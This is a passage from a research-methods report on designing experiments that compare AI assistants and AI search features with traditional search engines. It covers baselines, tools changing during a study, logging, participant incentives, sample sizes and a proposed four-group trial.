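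*The New Shape of Search* (2026) uses browsing records to compare sessions built around AI assistants with sessions built around search engines, but some of the search sessions included AI answers on the results page. The researchers expect these answers to increase the share of search sessions that never reach another website, which would make search engines look more like assistants. They say they have not demonstrated this, and that the effect on their other measures could be in either direction.

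Ma and colleagues checked more carefully that their search group saw no AI answers. They used the mainland Chinese version of Bing, which did not offer AI answers at the time, and confirmed from the screen recordings that none had appeared. They also excluded a student who had used AI against the rules. Khodakov's search group had no AI answers either. According to Scientific American, neither did the search group in the essay experiment. A control group that searches at home as usual, like the one in the health experiment by Bean and colleagues, is much harder to check.

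A search page with the AI features removed, showing only links, is the right baseline for measuring how AI answers affect people. But someone deciding whether to switch from Google to a chatbot needs a comparison with Google as it is, including its AI Overviews.

### What if the tool changes during the experiment?

In November 2026, Google changed its search tools several times within a week. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company gave all AI Mode users a new default model and started using it for the hardest AI Overview questions. This happened two days into a core update, a broad change to how Google ranks ordinary results. In a two-week experiment running at the time, both the AI group and the links group would have had a different tool by the end.

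People in the same group can also get different models. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*, reports that Google gave a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to Ultra subscribers first and to Pro subscribers less than a week later. Google also stopped showing the model's name at the top of AI Mode, so a screen recording may no longer show which model answered. A Google vice-president confirmed that the change was deliberate and said the company was considering how to bring back an indicator.

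The layout varies too. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*, describes a test in which Google removed the AI Mode tab and the follow-up box inside Overviews. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reports that in August some Overviews began to appear fully expanded on desktop without an official announcement. An expanded Overview pushes the links further down the page, which could reduce clicks even if the text is the same.

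Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning people to every group in the same proportions each day, so that a change affects all the groups equally. In the Washington Post's experiment, which ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024, the share of readers who got the AI answer varied from day to day. If the share had been higher around the presidential election on 5 November, the AI group would have contained more people searching for election news. The two groups differed slightly in the data the newspaper had on them before they searched. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* reports that adjusting for these differences and for the week of each reader's first search barely changed the results. This is reassuring, but less convincing than keeping the proportions the same each day would have been.

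Researchers also need a record of what each person saw. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that saves queries, ranked results, clicks and the text of any AI summary on Google or Bing, along with a copy of the page. Ordinary logs of queries and clicks would miss a summary that someone read without clicking. The developers have tried the extension on six scripted scenarios but not with real participants, and it does not yet record chatbots such as ChatGPT. It also needs an update whenever Google or Bing changes its page layout, so it includes a trial run for researchers to use before collecting data.

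A replica avoids most of these problems because researchers control it, but it lacks parts of the real product. The 2023 Google look-alike, for example, had no instant answers. A browser extension on the live site keeps those features and still lets researchers record what happened.

### Which results will go out of date?

Academic publishing is slow compared with AI development. Spatharioti and colleagues presented their car experiment two years after running it, and Bean and colleagues published their health experiment after 16 months. A result can still hold after several generations of models if it depends mainly on people's habits, but not if it depends on one model's mistakes.

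| Result | What it mostly depends on | Evidence from newer tools |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot confirmed a false conference date | GPT-3.5's errors | Newer models correct most false claims when asked about them directly |
| ChatGPT users gave homepages instead of flight links | No retrieval | Tools that open web pages do not have this limit |
| People accepted wrong answers without checking | Habits and the effort of checking | Most still did with Gemini 3 Flash in 2026 |
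| People left out symptoms | The way people describe their health | Chatbots that ask questions are more accurate |
| AI search took less time | Both the tool and its users | Slower in some 2026 experiments |
| AI search was more enjoyable | Both, and possibly novelty | Mixed |

Users' habits can also change. People who have used AI answers for years may learn which kinds of question to check, or may stop checking. A researcher who repeats an old experiment with a new tool and gets a different result cannot tell whether the tool or the people changed.

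Keeping the old model as one of the groups would solve this. Let *Y* be the average score with a given model in a given year. The total change splits into two parts:

$$Y_{\text{new},2027} - Y_{\text{old},2026} = (Y_{\text{new},2027} - Y_{\text{old},2027}) + (Y_{\text{old},2027} - Y_{\text{old},2026})$$

A repeat of the experiment should test both the old model and a newer one. Comparing the two models on the same year's users shows the effect of the newer model, and comparing the old model's results across years shows how people using it have changed. Companies withdraw their old models, so the old one should have downloadable weights that the researchers can store, together with saved copies of the web pages it uses. The participants must also come from the same kind of population each time.

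With several comparable experiments, researchers can estimate how much the result of a new one is likely to differ. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combines teaching trials whose average effect is probably positive, but the range predicted for a new trial is so wide that students would do worse with the AI in about one in five similar settings. For someone choosing a tool for their own school, that range matters more than the average. The trials of AI search still differ too much from each other for a useful estimate of this kind.

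### Do paid participants in a single session behave like ordinary users?

Spatharioti and colleagues recruited people who had completed at least 2,500 small online jobs and paid them $4 each, however long they took. The five car tasks took about 8 minutes with the AI tool and 17 with the search engine, so participants earned roughly $30 an hour with the AI tool and $14 with the search engine, leaving aside the tutorial and the survey. They may have rated the AI tool much higher partly because it raised their hourly pay. Ordinary users also value their time, but they don't usually earn money by finishing a search.

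The researchers also acknowledge that some participants may have thought their job was to repeat the tool's answer. They argue, correctly, that random assignment should spread such misunderstandings evenly between the groups. But the mistake would lower accuracy mainly in the AI group, because a search engine gives a list of links, with no single answer to repeat.

Bonuses for right answers would help with both problems. Spatharioti and colleagues warn that bonuses could also tempt people to look for answers outside the experiment. Browser logs would catch much of this, but not searches on a phone. Hedrih similarly suggests that participants in the learning experiments might have behaved differently if they had a personal stake in their advice. Offering the bonus to a random half of participants would show how much difference it makes.

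Xu and colleagues accepted only people who were in the US, spoke English as their first language and used a desktop computer. A phone shows much less of the page at once, so an AI answer can push every link off the screen. Results from desktop computers may therefore underestimate how often people read the answer without opening a link.

A single-session study also measures people while they are still learning. In the car experiment, both groups were slower on the first task than on later ones. Over time, AI users put more of the problem into each query while search engine users put in less, and most of this change came by the third task. If people adapt this much in a few minutes, they probably adapt further over months. Repeated sessions, like those in the essay experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, are better for studying the effects of novelty. Ma and colleagues caution against treating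 scores on their second task as evidence of lasting ability, because students still had their tools.

### What would a stronger comparison look like?

The main experiment would need about 2,100 people in four groups:

1. Links only, with every AI feature removed from the page.
2. The same links with an AI answer above them, written only from the linked pages by a model that the researchers can store and use again.
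3. Google as it is that day.
4. A current chatbot with retrieval.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the written answer when the information is the same. Comparing the last two would show which product works better, and comparing the first and third would show how much Google's extra features, most of which now use AI, help or harm its users.

The researchers would draw 240 questions at random from a log of real queries, with fixed shares of look-ups, comparisons, fact-checks and open-ended questions. They would write the scoring key before trying any question on the tools. Each person would answer six questions chosen at random. If the tools' relative performance varied as much from question to question as it did in the 2023 experiment, the choice of questions would add an uncertainty of about ±0.28 points out of ten, compared with ±0.55 if only 60 questions were used.

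**Sample size.** With three planned comparisons, each test should use a stricter threshold of about 1.7% instead of 5%, so that the chance of any false alarm stays near 5%. To detect 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power, each group then needs

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.39 + 0.84}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 525$$

people. This is also enough for a single equivalence test at the usual 5% level with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, which the researchers would register in advance.

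The researchers would time each question from when it appears until the person submits an answer, so that the time includes reading and writing. Raters would score the answers without knowing which tool produced them. People would rate their enjoyment after each question and earn a bonus for right answers. In the second group, the researchers would add a seventh question with a wrong AI answer, leave it out of the main accuracy score and correct the mistake afterwards. The links-only group would answer the same question, to show how many people get it wrong without seeing the AI answer. In the third and fourth groups, the researchers would use the tools' own mistakes instead of adding one. If 5% of answers were wrong, each of these groups would see about 158 wrong answers.

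To measure changes over time, all participants would return once a month for six months and use the same tool on new questions. A fall in enjoyment with the stored model would suggest that novelty was wearing off. Tests without any tool, a week after the first session and again at the end, would measure what people remembered. The researchers would need to recruit extra people to allow for dropouts and report how many left each group, because dropouts can make an unpopular tool look better than it is, as in the AI Mode experiment.

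An extension like the one by He and colleagues would log every query, click and results page, including any AI answer. These logs can contain private information, so participants should use test accounts and know when recording starts and stops.

Other researchers could judge how far the results apply if the publication included:

- The dates of the sessions and any known changes to the tools during that time.
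- The model, settings and subscription level for each tool, or a statement that the company did not disclose them.
- Whether retrieval was on, and how often the tool used it.
- The share of searches in each group that showed an AI answer.
- The full questions, where they came from and how the raters scored them.
- The devices people used, their earlier experience with each tool and how the researchers paid them.
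- The number of people who dropped out of each group, and the reasons for any exclusions.
- The result for each question, as well as the average.
- The saved pages and AI answers, with personal details removed.
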